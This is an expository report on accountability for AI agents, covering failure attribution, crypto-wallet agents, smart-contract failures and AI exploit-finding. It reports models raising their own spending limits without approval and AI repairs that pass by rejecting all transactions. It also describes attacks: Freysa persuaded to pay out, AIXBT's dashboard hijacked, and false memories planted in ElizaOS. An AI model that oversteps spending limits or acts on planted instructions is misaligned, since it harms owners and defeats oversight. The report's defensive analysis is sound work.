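Now suppose the freight company has done all of this. The agent's log is complete, a second writer's ledger matches it, and the company anchored both on time. The container holds 40 lamps, but both records show that the model read the blurred packing list as 400, a dispatcher approved the message at 14:02, and the agent sent it.

Comparing the records will not reveal this error, because they agree with one another and with what the agent did. The retailer can still use them to prove that the figure came from the freight company's agent and arrived before the payment. The freight company can prove that the scan was already blurred when its agent received it, which may shift part of the blame to whoever made the scan.

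The records also let an investigator look for the step that went wrong. That is easy here because the log has only a few entries, but many agents take more than 100 steps before anyone notices a failure.

### How often a full log reveals the faulty step

*Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?* (Zhang, Yin and colleagues, 2025) introduces Who&When, a dataset of 184 logs of failed runs by groups of agents. Three experts marked the decisive step in each log, the earliest step whose correction would have made the run succeed. This took them 84 hours in total, or about 27 minutes per log, and they were unsure about 15% to 30% of their answers. Language models given the same logs correctly named the responsible agent at best 53.5% of the time and the decisive step at best 14.2% of the time.

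Later methods do better. *Error-Propagation Modeling for Failure Attribution in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (Liao, Zhai and colleagues, 2026) traces how an error spreads from step to step, then asks a model whether correcting each suspect step would have prevented the failure. *CatchBench* (2026) gives newer models the whole log.

Other researchers have collected new logs. Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Seeing the Whole Elephant*, recorded what each agent received as well as what it produced. Zhang, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *LongRCA Bench*, gathered 1,140 much longer runs, in which the agents typically took 48 steps after the decisive one.

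| Logs | Method | Correct step named |
|---|---|---|
| Who&When, all 184 | Best of the three methods in the original study | 14.2% |
| Who&When, 58 from a hand-built system | Tracing how errors spread | 32.8% |
| Who&When, 126 from automatically built systems | Tracing how errors spread | 50.0% |
| The same 126 | GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5 reading the log | 45.2% to 50.0% |
| 220 logs with inputs and outputs | An agent that searches the log | 30.3% |
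| The same 220 | The same, with the ability to rerun the system | 33.3% |
| 1,140 long logs | Best of six methods | 24.1% |
| 200 of the long logs | The same method with Kimi K3 | 31.5% |

These figures aren't strictly comparable. For instance, the models that read the 220 logs also received the correct answer to the task, which an investigator often doesn't have. But even in the best results, the models missed the decisive step about half the time on the easier logs and more often on the long ones. Models released since these tests may do better.

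Part of the difficulty is missing information. When Chen and colleagues removed the agents' inputs and the system description from the logs, accuracy fell from 30% to 17%. They also judged that at least 21% of the Who&When failures can't be reliably traced from the agents' outputs alone. These results are a good reason to record the source documents an agent used, as the Agent Flight Recorder does, or the full requests sent to the model, as the second writer does.

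A better log won't help when people disagree about what counts as the faulty step. Human experts often do, which makes an accuracy of 30% less disappointing. In *LongRCA Bench*, two people who independently annotated the same run chose the same step only 40.3% of the time. In *TRAJDEBUG* (2026), three people annotated each of 110 failed coding runs, and in 24 runs no two of them chose the same step.

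Some of the disagreement comes from definitions. Suppose the freight company also ran an agent to check the message against the packing list, and it missed the error. Under the rules of *LongRCA Bench*, the faulty step is the original misreading, because later steps only passed it on. Chen and colleagues would choose the missed check, because the error could still have been corrected until then. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026), a study of 95 failed runs, separately records where an error began and which step's correction would have prevented the failure.

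Many failures have no single wrong action. Naagarajan and Streif (2026), in *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution*, replayed 596 failed customer-service runs and found an action that put the goal out of reach in only 66 of them. In the rest, the agent stopped before finishing. Datasets often label the point where the agent gave up as the decisive step, so a rule that always picks the last step was right 67% to 96% of the time without using the log's contents. High accuracy on such data is therefore weak evidence that a method can find the cause of a failure.

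### Repair, liability and lessons

Fixing a mistake requires less exact attribution than assigning blame for it. The freight company doesn't need to decide whether the misreading or the missed check was the decisive step, because it can fix both. It can also search its logs for other shipments where the same version of the model read a count from a scan, and have the warehouse recount those before anyone pays. Without the records, it would have to recheck every shipment or wait for customers to complain.

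The company might conclude that it needs a new rule, for example that the agent may not send a count read from a scan until the warehouse has confirmed it. The company could then rerun the logged case to test whether the rule stops the message. The log can't show that the rule will prevent the next mistake, which may involve a clear document with a wrong number in it.

The records show what each side sent and when, which may be enough to settle liability if the contract makes the freight company responsible for its counts. They don't show whether the company was careless. The approval at 14:02 shows that somebody used the dispatcher's account to approve the message, but not whether that person opened the scan or understood that a payment depended on it. *Auditable Claims about AI Agents* likewise separates a finding that an action broke a policy from the question of who is legally responsible.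 Here the agent may not have broken a policy, since the dispatcher approved the message as the rules required. A court would have to decide whether approving a count from a blurred scan was reasonable, and the freight company's complete log could be the retailer's best evidence that it was not.

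## Agents that control cryptocurrency wallets, 2024 to 2026

An agent with a cryptocurrency wallet can send money to an anonymous stranger within seconds, so even if records help a court decide who should pay, there may be nobody to collect from. Between 2024 and 2026, agents paid out money because someone had persuaded the model, an intruder had taken over the software around it, or the agent had lost track of its own balance. The blockchain accepted these transfers as valid.

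### From a tool call to a signed transaction

A cryptocurrency wallet consists of keys and the software that uses them. The money itself is a balance on the ledger, and anyone who can sign with the private key can spend it. To give an agent a wallet is to give its harness a way of getting signatures. A payment usually goes through five steps:

1. The model writes a tool call with a recipient, a token and an amount, such as 800 USDC (a token pegged to the dollar) for the freight company.
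2. The harness passes the call to the wallet software, which adds technical details, including a serial number that prevents anyone from submitting the same transaction twice.
3. The wallet software checks the transaction against any limits the owner has set.
4. It signs the transaction with the private key and sends it to the network.
5. The computers that maintain the chain check the signature, the serial number and the balance, and then move the money.

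The owner may keep the wallet's key on their own machine or leave it with a wallet company. *I-HITL* (Breckenridge, Vilardell and colleagues, 2026) describes a common design in which the agent uses the wallet through the company's interface, under a spending policy set by the user. The company asks for a person's approval before changing that policy.

A model rarely needs to see the private key to the wallet it controls. In *Real AI Agents with Fake Memories*, Patlan, Sheng and colleagues (2025) studied ElizaOS, an open-source framework whose bots together managed more than $25 million. ElizaOS keeps private keys in a part of the software that the model can't read. This stops the model from leaking the keys, but a deceived model can still lose the money by requesting the wrong transaction.

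The network can't distinguish a payment by a manipulated agent from one the agent's owner wanted. In step 5, the computers receive a valid signature from the right key but no information about the conversation that led to it.

### Persuasion, intrusion and a lost memory

In 2024, Truth Terminal, a chatbot that posted philosophical remarks on X, drew attention to agents that hold money. The investor Marc Andreessen gave it $50,000 in bitcoin to support its development. According to Patlan and colleagues, its portfolio held $37.5 million by December, and its success led to the creation of ElizaOS. Truth Terminal showed that a bot could hold enough money to be worth attacking.

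**Freysa** was an agent with a cryptocurrency wallet and an instruction never to release the money. In November 2024 its makers challenged the public to get the money out. Anyone could pay a fee to send the agent a message, and most of each fee was added to the prize. The 482nd message misdescribed what the payout function did, the model called the function, and the sender received about $47,000. Nobody had broken into the software, which executed the model's function call. An instruction that holds for 481 messages is still poor protection for a wallet if strangers can keep trying to empty it. Further contests with other tasks followed.

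AIXBT, an agent that posted market commentary on X, lost 55.5 ether in March 2025, worth about $106,000 at the time. Its maintainer said that an intruder had gained access to the agent's control dashboard and queued instructions there. The weak point was therefore the software around the model. Even a model trained to reject instructions from strangers might have followed these, because they came through a channel meant for its operators.

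Lobstar Wilde lost its tokens through its own mistake. On 20 February 2026, Nik Pash, an OpenAI employee, gave the agent a wallet with $50,000 in SOL, the currency of the Solana blockchain, and told it to make no mistakes. According to SolanaFloor's *The Hardest I Have Ever Laughed*, strangers created a token named after the agent and gave the agent 5% of the supply. It began sending small amounts of the token to people who asked for help. Two days after the launch, a user on X asked for 4 SOL, a little over $300, to treat an uncle's tetanus. The agent sent him its entire holding of the token, more than 52 million.

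Estimates of the loss vary because the token's price was unstable. SolanaFloor values the transfer at about $441,000, while Sikder (2026), in *AI Crypto Bot “Accidentally” Drops 52 Million Memecoin, Flooding an X Wallet*, values it at about $250,000. The recipient reportedly sold all the tokens within 15 minutes but received only about $40,000, probably because there were too few buyers for that many.

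There are two explanations for the mistake. ChainCatcher reported that a decimal point was misplaced, so the bot sent 52,439,283 tokens instead of 52,439. According to Pash, an earlier session had crashed before the software could save the agent's memory. The restarted agent still had its personality and notes, but had lost the record that it already owned a large stock of tokens. It bought a few for the gift, checked its balance, treated all 52 million as the new purchase and sent them.

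Pash's account is more convincing because it explains why the bot sent exactly its whole balance, an amount that a misplaced decimal point would produce only by coincidence. The story about the uncle may have been false, but it only led the bot to intend another small gift like those it was already making, and the bot itself got the amount wrong.

### False memories planted in ElizaOS

Lobstar Wilde had forgotten something true. Patlan and colleagues tested what happens when an agent remembers something false.

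Researchers first tried a simple attack on an ElizaOS agent connected to an X account and a wallet with test money. They posted a reply on X asking the agent for a small transfer, and it sent the money. It also sent real money when they repeated the request on Ethereum's main network. The attack stopped working once they marked outside text as data and told the model not to follow instructions in it.

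That defence failed against false memories. ElizaOS kept its conversations with all users, on all platforms, in one database, and used them to decide what to do. The researchers used a message on the chat service Discord to place a false record in that database, where it became part of the agent's own history. When a different, innocent user later asked for a transfer on X, the agent sent the money to the attacker's address.

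To measure the effect on a larger scale, Patlan and colleagues built 135 multi-step tasks, such as trading tokens or voting on proposals, and 564 attacks on them. They tested four models, placing the same malicious instructions either in outside data or in the agent's memory. Both kinds of attack succeeded less often against stronger models. With Claude 3.7 Sonnet, attacks through outside data almost never worked, but attacks through memory still succeeded 55.1% of the time. Stricter prompts, including one requiring confirmation before every financial transaction, also helped much less against attacks through memory than against attacks through outside data.

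In these tests, the researchers put the false memories directly into the model's prompt, so the 55.1% figure measures only how often an agent acts on a false memory it already has. The Discord experiment shows that planting a false memory is possible, but not how often it would work.

Additional training helped more than warnings did. The researchers trained a 14-billion-parameter model on 2,199 blockchain tasks with added false memories and on 3,000 ordinary tasks, then tested it on 31 single-step tasks. The training reduced successful attacks from 103 of 121 (85.1%) to two (1.7%), and the model did slightly better on the same tasks without an attack. The result may not carry over to longer tasks, or to attackers who study the trained model to find wording that still works.

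*Proof-of-Execution Memory* (2026) lists several defences of this kind that were reported to have almost eliminated malicious instructions on a standard test, but notes that new attacks designed around such defences have repeatedly beaten them.

Later tests found that false memories are hard to keep out. In *Injection-Execution Dissociation* (2026), agents read a document containing a false rule and saved it to memory in all 2,520 attack runs. None of the defences prevented this, because none checked what the agent saved. In the 2,160 runs where the agent could still look up stored facts, it retrieved the false rule every time. The runs differed only in whether the agent then acted on it. *When Claws Remember but Do Not Tell* (2026) studied personal agents that read email and found that attackers could plant memories in every model and framework it tested. Instructions, filters and labels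 on outside content reduced the problem but did not eliminate it.

*memorywire* (2026), a proposed standard format for agent memory, logs every entry with an identifier, so an investigator can trace a false memory to the request that created it and remove it. By default, it doesn't require anyone to approve an entry before it is stored. It guarantees only that the agent reads back what it wrote, even if the entry is false.

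Trusted hardware can stop the owner of a computer from editing an agent's memory, but *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* warns that the owner could still interrupt the agent and restore an earlier version, erasing everything it has learned since. Lobstar Wilde's crash had much the same effect by accident. Some systems prevent such rollbacks by having a group of computers agree on which version is the latest, a task that suits a replicated ledger. Neither the hardware nor the ledger would have kept out the false record from Discord, because ElizaOS saved that record itself.

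### How much agents were paying in 2026

Most payments by software were far smaller than the sums in these incidents, and many went through x402, a standard that Coinbase introduced in May 2025 for making payments within ordinary web requests. Hodge (2026) explains in *Who's Actually Paying?* that a program asks a server for something, such as data, and the server replies with a price. The program then repeats the request with a signed authorisation to pay, without a person approving the purchase. A service called a facilitator checks the authorisation, submits the payment to a blockchain and covers the network fee.

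Grigera Naón (2026), in *AI agents are on a shopping spree*, reports a count by the analysis firm Chainalysis. Software had made about 1,500 x402 payments on Base by mid-2025 and more than 138 million by the third quarter of 2026. More than 87% were for less than 10 cents. The median time between a wallet's first deposit and its first payment fell from 73 days in late 2025 to 18 minutes.

Very different totals appear in other firms' publications, including Visa's *Agentic payments from the ground up* (2026) and Bitquery's *The x402 protocol moved $2.6 billion last month* (2026).

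| Source | What it covers | Payments | Value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grigera Naón, citing Chainalysis | Base, to the third quarter of 2026 | Over 138 million | Mostly under 10 cents each |
| Hodge | Base, Solana and Polygon, from May 2025 to September 2026 | 198.9 million | $52.7 million |
| Visa | All x402 payments since May 2025, adjusted | 109.6 million | $15.0 million |
| Bitquery | Five Ethereum-type chains, August 2026 only | 18.3 million | $2.59 billion |

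Bitquery's total is so large because it includes every payment that uses the same kind of signed authorisation. One contract, which moves USDC between blockchains and is unrelated to agents, accounted for 88% of the money.

The number of payments is misleading too. Bitquery found one wallet on Base that had paid the same address 13.2 million times in 52 days. On Polygon, a few hundred addresses had made 5.7 million payments of exactly one cent to a few dozen others. Together, these made up 83% of the payments Bitquery classed as agent payments. The rest came to about 2.2 million a month.

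Even those may not come from language models, since a simple script that buys the same data every minute leaves the same trace. Hodge excluded wallets that paid themselves, bulk payments from one or two buyers, and sellers with fewer than ten buyers. That left $25.6 million, of which 0.6% to 7.5%, or roughly $150,000 to $1.9 million over 16 months, appeared to come from agents. The lower figure is probably too low because it leaves out agents that buy only one service. Still, the theft from AIXBT was about two-thirds of that lower estimate, which suggests the largest risks were in wallets that held or traded assets.

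Coinbase sells tools for both uses. Its AgentKit, released in 2024, let developers give their agents wallets. Coinbase for Agents, launched in June 2026, lets assistants such as Claude and ChatGPT trade from a customer's account and pay for services through x402. Riley (2026), in *Coinbase for Agents lets AI assistants trade crypto and move money*, reports that customers set a spending limit and choose whether the agent trades from their main balance or from a separate portfolio. Coinbase planned to add more exact rules, such as a maximum trade size. A separate portfolio limits the agent's losses to the money in it, provided the agent can't spend other funds or borrow.

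### Cards, escrow and refunds

When an agent pays by card, a bank stands between the buyer and the seller. The seller requests the money, and the buyer can later dispute the charge and may get it back. With cryptocurrency the payer sends the money, which Fenwick's *Is 2026 the Year of Agentic Payments?* calls a "push system", and nobody in the middle can reverse the payment. (The company behind USDC can freeze tokens at a particular address, but freezing them doesn't return them to the buyer.)

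Technology companies are also building ways for agents to make card-style purchases. Hodge lists a standard from OpenAI and Stripe that lets people buy from merchants within a conversation with an assistant, and one from Google for verifying that the user authorised an agent's purchase. Evidence of authorisation matters in a dispute because the bank has to decide whether a customer who gave an agent a card also agreed to what it bought. If the bank gets this wrong, the merchant may lose both the goods and the money.

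Reversible payments cost money to provide, so they suit larger purchases. If an agent buys data for two cents, the card fee can exceed the price, and the buyer loses little if the data is bad. But if the retailer had made its $800 payment for lamps by card, it could have disputed the charge after finding 40 lamps in the container.

A smart contract can provide some of this protection by holding the money in escrow. Bitquery describes a contract on Base that merchants use for ordinary sales. The buyer authorises a payment, the contract holds it, and the merchant's payment processor then captures or cancels it. In August 2026 the contract recorded 168,413 captures, 109 cancellations and 70 refunds. Bitquery takes the low refund rate to mean that buyers were satisfied. It could also mean that refunds were hard to get, because the chain doesn't record unsuccessful refund requests.

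### Rules that act before the money moves

A smart contract can stop a payment that a log would only help people review afterward. In a smart-contract wallet, the account is a program, so the owner can require other conditions for a payment besides the agent's signature.

| Rule | What it can prevent | What it still allows |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum per payment or per day | Lobstar Wilde's transfer, if the maximum were $500 | Repeated losses below the maximum |
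| List of allowed recipients | Payments to a stranger's address | Overpaying a listed recipient |
| Delay before large payments | Any large mistake the owner notices in time | Mistakes that nobody notices |
| Second signature | Payments by the agent alone | Payments that the second signer wrongly approves |

Each rule also hinders some legitimate transactions. Patlan and colleagues point out that a list of approved recipients is impractical for people who often pay new addresses. Freysa's makers could not have used one because nobody knew in advance who would win.

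A wallet company can enforce the same rules on its own servers, where they are easier to change. A contract enforces them even if the company is hacked, but neither method stops an intruder who can change the rules. At AIXBT, for example, a spending limit would have made little difference if the intruder had been able to raise it from the same dashboard.

Many systems ask a person to approve risky actions or changes to the rules. Breckenridge and colleagues found that nine of ten models raised their own spending limit without the owner's approval in at least one test, because the agents had access to the approval channel. *Approve What, Exactly?* (2026) sets out two requirements for a useful approval: a compromised agent must be unable to produce it, and it must apply to exactly the action that is carried out. An approval can fail the second requirement if the agent writes the summary that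 the person approving reads. That person could approve "payment for lamps" while the transaction sends the money somewhere else.

### A test of contract-enforced limits

A transaction can also become harmful after someone has checked it. Between the check and the payment, a price may move, or the owner of another contract may change how that contract works. Ghosh (2026), in *Proof-Gated Signing*, designed a guard for such cases. The guard holds the key, so the agent can't sign anything alone. For each proposed transaction, it works as follows:

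1. The guard runs the transaction on a copy of the blockchain and records how the wallet's balances would change.
2. It refuses the transaction if it breaks a fixed rule, for instance by sending money to the personal account of someone who is not on the list of payees.
3. It uses a solver, a program that checks logical statements, to confirm that the loss would stay within the limits even if prices moved by up to 0.5%.
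4. It signs the transaction together with a set of minimum results, such as the least amount of ether the wallet must receive.
5. The wallet contract carries out the transaction and compares the outcome with these minimums. If any of them is not met, the contract cancels the whole transaction.

The limits in step 3 are

L ≤ s · V + f, and L + earlier losses ≤ W

V is the value the wallet sends out, excluding payments to listed payees. L is V minus the value the wallet receives. Ghosh set s to 3%, f to $25 and W to $5,000 per session. If an agent exchanges $10,000 of USDC for ether worth $9,800, L is $200. The limit on L is 3% of $10,000 plus $25, or $325, so the exchange goes through.

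Ghosh compared the guard with simpler checks in 140 harmful scenarios and 120 harmless ones:

| Check | Harmful scenarios prevented | Harmless scenarios allowed | Total taken by attackers |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 100% | $12.18 million |
| List of allowed contracts and recipients | 71.4% | 83.3% | $558,000 |
| Trial run and loss limits, without minimum results | 57.9% | 97.5% | $855,000 |
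| Full guard | 93.6% | 97.5% | $42,000 |

In 50 of the harmful scenarios, conditions changed after the check. The version without minimum results missed all 50, while no attacker profited under the full guard. Since the two versions are otherwise the same, this is good evidence that the contract's final check kept attackers from profiting.

The percentages are weaker evidence about real attacks, because Ghosh designed both the guard and the scenarios. The scenarios cover 14 types of attack, with ten variants of each. Variants of one type almost always had the same result, so as evidence the 93.6% is closer to 13 successes in 14 independent tests than to 131 in 140.

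Ghosh also asked Claude Opus 5.5 to review transactions in half of the scenarios. The model prevented 58.3% of the attacks, and seeing the trial run's results did not improve this figure. In one type of attack, the attacker changed a contract after the check. The model approved two of five such transactions without the trial run and all five with it, because the trial run had shown the contract before the change.

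The guard could not stop an attacker who took a little at a time. In one type of attack, the agent made 20 to 30 exchanges that each lost about 1.8%, within the 3% limit. The session limit kept the total loss below $5,000, compared with up to $10,800 without a guard, but a new session would start a new $5,000 allowance. The session limit also counts ordinary fees as losses, so it can block legitimate transactions. In simulations of ordinary business, 183 of 200 transactions went through, and the session limit blocked nine of the other 17.

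The first version of the guard's rules credited payees with the amount the agent meant to send instead of the amount they received. An attacker could therefore divert up to 90% of a payment made in a token whose owner can charge a fee on each transfer. An audit found the flaw before publication, whereas flaws in contracts that already held money have cost far more. The guard also doesn't cover authorisations that one party signs outside a transaction and another submits later. Payments through x402 work this way, so they would need a separate limit.

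None of these rules would help the retailer whose agent pays $800 for lamps that are missing from the container. If the freight company is a listed payee, the formula subtracts the payment and gives a loss of zero, whether the container holds 400 lamps or 40.

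## The DAO and other contract failures: what unchangeable rules cost

An unchangeable smart contract protects a spending limit from intruders, but it also prevents the owner from correcting a mistake. Ghosh corrected the payment guard's rules before any money depended on them. Between 2016 and 2022, the people behind four other contracts could not repair theirs in time. None of these failures involved a language model, but many designs for agents would use the same kind of rules for votes, penalties and payments.

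### The DAO

The DAO, which opened on 30 April 2016, was an investment fund designed to have no managers, so that none could misuse the money. Investors paid in ether and received tokens that let them vote on which projects to finance. A contract on Ethereum held the money, counted the votes and paid the winning projects. Any profits were to go to the investors. After a four-week sale, the contract held 11.5 million ether, about 14% of all the ether then in existence.

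Members who disagreed with the majority could "split" from The DAO and take their share into a new fund, called a child DAO. The split function was flawed because it sent the money before updating the member's balance. In between, the member's own program could request another split, and the contract would pay again based on the old balance. A member with 100 ether who made 30 requests this way would receive 3,000.

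On 17 June 2016, someone used the flaw to move 3.6 million ether, almost a third of the fund, into a child DAO. WithSecure (2016) valued the transferred ether at about $53 million.

The flaw was already public. Three days earlier, CoinDesk's *Leaderless DAO Put to the Test Following Ethereum Vulnerability* (2016) had described it as "reportedly fixed". Slock.it, the company that developed the code, had published a corrected version on 12 June and urged The DAO to adopt it. According to CIO's *A blockchain 'smart contract' could cost investors millions*, Slock.it's founder wrote that the problem was not "putting any DAO funds at risk today". But the correction could not take effect in the running contract until the members approved it, and they had not yet done so.

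Another of The DAO's rules gave people time to respond, because it blocked withdrawals from a new child DAO for about 27 days. On the day of the attack, Ethereum's co-founder Buterin announced in *CRITICAL UPDATE Re* (2016) a proposal for a soft fork, which would tighten the network's rules so that its computers rejected any transaction that took ether out of The DAO or its children. Eleven days later, Lange warned in *Security Alert* (2016) that the soft fork would let attackers make the computers run large amounts of code without paying for gas, which would slow the network and keep out legitimate transactions.

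The only remaining option was a hard fork, a change that older software rejects. The Ethereum Foundation's *To fork or not to fork* (2016) explained that an online poll weighted by ether holdings would decide whether Geth, a widely used program for running Ethereum, adopted the fork by default. The fork took effect on 20 July, 33 days after the attack and before the attacker had withdrawn the money. It moved the ether to a new contract, where investors could reclaim it.

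A minority kept following the old rules. Their chain, Ethereum Classic, was still active in late 2026, and its ledger records the attacker's transfers as valid.

### "Code is law"

CIO summed up one side of the dispute as "On Ethereum, code is law." Some members called the attack unethical but valid, since it followed the rules as coded and anyone could have read the code before investing. *DAO Wars* (Szilágyi, 2016), a post on Ethereum's official blog, noted that people disagreed on "whether there's even a problem to fix in the first place". This side also had reason to worry about the precedent. If a majority can take ether from an account because it disapproves of how the owner got it, every other account depends on the majority's approval too, and governments could ask for ether to be taken from people they disapprove of.

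Supporters of the fork replied that investors had agreed to join a fund, and that this agreement did not include a programming error. Szilágyi wrote that "it takes much more effort to write smart contracts than we originally anticipated". A lawyer argued in an essay on Hacking Distributed (*Posts from June 2016*, 2016) that "smart contracts need escape hatches". Buterin advised authors to keep no more than about $10 million in a contract unless its users could agree to replace a faulty version. Nobody had to accept the fork, since those who rejected it could stay on the original chain, now called Ethereum Classic.

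The fork's supporters had the better argument about what investors had agreed to, but their opponents were right that no blockchain entry is safe from a large enough majority. Ordinary victims can't count on such a rescue, because no network would fork to reverse a loss as small as $800 worth of lamps. In The DAO's case, the attacker had taken more than 4% of all ether, the waiting period left a month to organise, and many of the people voting had probably invested in The DAO themselves.

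### Three later failures

The next large loss came from a deletion rather than a theft. Parity, a software company, offered wallets that required several owners to sign each payment. It put most of the wallets' code into one shared contract, called a library, instead of copying the full code into every wallet. According to the law firm Proskauer, Parity released the library on 20 July 2017 without claiming ownership of it. On 6 November, a user called devops199 became its owner and deleted it.

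This blocked 513,774 ether in 587 wallets, worth about $160 million according to CoinDesk's *Parity Team Publishes Postmortem on $160 Million Ether Freeze*. Sophos reports that Parity had received a recommendation that would have prevented this, but had treated it as an enhancement and left it for a later update. The owners had required several signatures as a precaution, but all their wallets depended on a single component that none of them controlled. The loss was about three times The DAO's in dollars, but only a seventh of it in ether. Ethereum's users could not agree on a fork to release the ether, and it is still frozen.

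Compound, a lending service on Ethereum, kept losing tokens to an error that everyone could see. It rewards its users with a token called COMP, and in September 2021 the token's holders approved an update, Proposal 62, that paid some users far too much. Robert Leshner, who founded the company behind Compound, said that nobody had the controls to stop the payments and that any change would take seven days. He first estimated that at most 280,000 COMP could be lost, according to The Block's *Compound bug leaves $80 million in COMP at risk of being misrewarded*. That maximum later rose to 490,000 COMP, or about $150 million. By 3 October users had taken 354,000 COMP and returned 117,000, leaving a loss of about $74 million, according to CoinMarketCap's *Compound's $150M Bug Fixed but Two-Day Wait Remains*.

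Within hours of the discovery, one member drafted Proposal 63 to suspend the rewards. About 87% of the votes were in favour, but the suspension would also have disrupted other services built on Compound, and the proposal was cancelled on 6 October. Proposal 64 fixed the error without disrupting those services. By Compound's count, it passed by 1,037,107 votes to none and took effect on 8 October.

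According to Blockworks, Compound introduced the seven-day process to keep anyone from rushing malicious code through, and so that the company would no longer be the main decision-maker. Leshner did not blame decentralisation for the losses. But the process worked as designed, and it stopped the company from helping as effectively as it would have stopped an attacker. Compound's waiting period delayed the repair, unlike The DAO's, which had delayed the attacker's withdrawal.

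Beanstalk, which issued a token meant to keep a stable price, had a faster procedure. Halborn's *Explained* describes an emergency route that let a two-thirds majority carry out a proposal after 24 hours. On 17 April 2022 an attacker used this route to pass a proposal that handed over the project's assets. The attacker got the voting power with a flash loan of more than $1 billion. Lenders ask for no security on a flash loan because the whole transaction fails unless the borrower repays within it. The attacker borrowed, voted, took the assets and repaid the loan in one transaction. CertiK's *Revisiting Beanstalk Farms Exploit* puts the loss at about $182 million and the attacker's profit at $76 million.

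Veridise's *Flash loan governance vulnerability* says of the Beanstalk attack that "no contract was broken." The contract counted the votes that existed at that moment, as it was written to do. Counting the tokens people held at an earlier time would have made the flash loan useless. An audit had not prevented the attack, and the auditor later said that the code in use differed from the code it had checked. Blockworks' *Algo Stablecoin Protocol Beanstalk Cut Down by Governance Hijack* reports that the developers disputed this.

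Compound's slow procedure would have given Beanstalk's users a week to notice the malicious proposal, while Beanstalk's fast one could have stopped Compound's payments within about a day. A designer who chooses a single speed for all changes has to accept either the risk that a malicious proposal passes before users notice it or the risk that a fault continues while its fix is delayed.

### Remedies and the people who control them

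Developers can now repair a running contract or limit the damage in several ways. Each gives a person or group power that no one was supposed to have under the original promise of "no trusted party".

| Remedy | Where it could have helped | Who gains power |
|---|---|---|
| Replaceable code behind a fixed address | Parity, by connecting the wallets to a new library | Whoever can replace the code, and so rewrite any rule |
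| Delay before changes | Beanstalk, if the delay had been longer and someone had read the proposal | Whoever can cancel a change during the delay |
| Emergency pause | Compound, by stopping the payments at once | Whoever can freeze everyone's money |
| Guardian keys, several of which must sign | Compound, by approving a quick repair | Enough guardians acting together to overrule the members |

Developers can make a contract's code replaceable by having users send their transactions to a proxy, a small contract whose address never changes. The proxy forwards each request to a second contract that contains the rules, and an administrator can point the proxy to a replacement. Only 153 of 541 exploited contracts in *CyberChainBench* (Huang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) used a proxy. The owners of the other 388 could not have replaced the faulty code at the same address.

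The administrator of a proxy has much the same power over the rules as the administrator of a company's database. One difference is that users can see on the public chain when the rules are replaced. If the replacement takes effect after a delay, they may be able to withdraw their money first.

After Compound's loss, Tally compared several emergency powers. Compound's competitor Aave had a partly centralised way to bypass normal votes. Another option was a faster vote that needed a larger majority. Beanstalk's emergency route worked this way, but a larger majority gives no protection if an attacker can borrow enough votes to reach it.

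A contract is safer if it is easy to pause and hard to change. The freight contract might let any one of three guardians pause payments for a week, but not move money or change a rule. Changes would still need a vote and a delay. A dishonest guardian could then delay the $800 payment but not take it. The contract would also have to limit repeated pauses, or one guardian could block the payment forever.

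### AI agents that search contracts for flaws

In all four cases the flaw was there for anyone to find. AI agents have since made the search much cheaper.

In 2025, Xiao, Killian and colleagues, in a project with Anthropic, gave ten models 405 contracts that attackers had exploited since 2020. Working only in simulation, the models together successfully attacked 207 of them. Some of these attacks could have been in the training data, so the researchers also tested models on contracts exploited later. Three models succeeded on 55.8% of these and took a simulated $4.6 million, 92% of it from two contracts.

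The researchers then had two agents examine 2,849 recent contracts with no known flaws. The agents found two new flaws, worth $3,694 in simulation. One full search with GPT-5 cost $3,476, or $1.22 per contract, so an attacker would barely have made a profit. Four days after the discovery, a real attacker independently used one of the flaws to take about $1,000.

The 2026 results are much stronger. In *Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits*, Cheng, Lucas and colleagues (2026) tested Anthropic's models on 12 contract flaws that had become public after the models' training data ended, giving each model eight attempts per contract. Claude Mythos Preview exploited all 12 and took a simulated $35 million, about 75% more than the next-best model. Simulated revenue had been doubling every 0.7 months across recent models, but that rate is a poor guide to the future because it depends on a few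 valuable contracts and can't continue once a model has exploited every flaw in the test.

Models have improved since May. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports a score of 100% on ExploitBench, up from 78.5% for the company's previous model. ExploitBench tests attacks on a web browser's engine, so the score is only indirect evidence about attacks on contracts.

Other tests show that agents are worse at finding and fixing flaws than at exploiting them. OpenAI's *Introducing EVMbench* (2026) tested agents on serious flaws from earlier audits. The best agents exploited 72% of the flaws but found only 45.6% and fixed 41.5%, as The Decoder's *New benchmark shows AI agents can exploit most smart contract vulnerabilities* reports. The exact scores are uncertain. The security firm OpenZeppelin (2026) found that at least four of the flaws rated highly severe could not be exploited in practice. *Re-Evaluating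 EVMBench* (Peng, Wu and Zhou, 2026) notes that the audits were published before any of the tested models were released, so the models may have seen the answers.

In Huang and colleagues' tests, OpenAI's Codex running GPT-5.5 blocked the original attack in 47.9% of the contracts it tried to repair, but only 23.4% of its repairs also left ordinary transactions working. Gemini 3.1 Pro blocked 98.9% of the attacks but also kept ordinary transactions working in only 1.1% of cases. A repair can stop an attack by making the contract reject every transaction, which leaves it useless to its owners, so someone should test an AI-written repair on ordinary transactions before installing it.

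The same agents can check a contract before release, and Xiao and colleagues designed their software for this use too. To test how well this works, the audit firm Dedaub had AI agents repeat eight of its past audits without seeing the reports. Mansouri reports the late 2026 results in *AI Smart Contract Audit*. On the six audits of Solidity code, the typical agent found 45% of the serious bugs, up from 23% in June, and all the agents together found 73%. Across the eight audits, they also found 16 serious bugs that the human auditors had missed. A single prompt to a leading model cost between $13 and $22 per 10,000 lines of code.

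Dedaub sells audits, so it has a reason to conclude that AI can't replace them. It also ran each agent only once. But Mansouri fairly points out that an attacker needs one serious bug in any contract, while an auditor has to find as many as possible in one particular contract.

Unchangeable code gives attackers a further advantage. Before release, its author can search for bugs only with the models then available, but attackers can search again whenever a better model appears. A contract that passed a check in June 2026 may contain bugs that agents could find by October. At $1.22 per search, examining a contract that holds $1 million is profitable on average even if the chance of taking the money is only one in 800,000. Owners can also repeat the search and repair a replaceable contract, but if the contract is unchangeable, they can at best move the money elsewhere before an attacker takes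 it.

### Three fixed rules for agents

Rules for agents can also fail without a bug, because circumstances change. Suppose the seven freight agents work under a contract that nobody can amend.

The contract requires five votes to release the payment. This **hard-coded quorum** suits seven agents, but three of the companies later shut theirs down, perhaps because a provider retired the model they used. The other four agents agree that the lamps have arrived, but they can't release the payment. The money is stuck, as it was at Parity, even though every part of this contract works.

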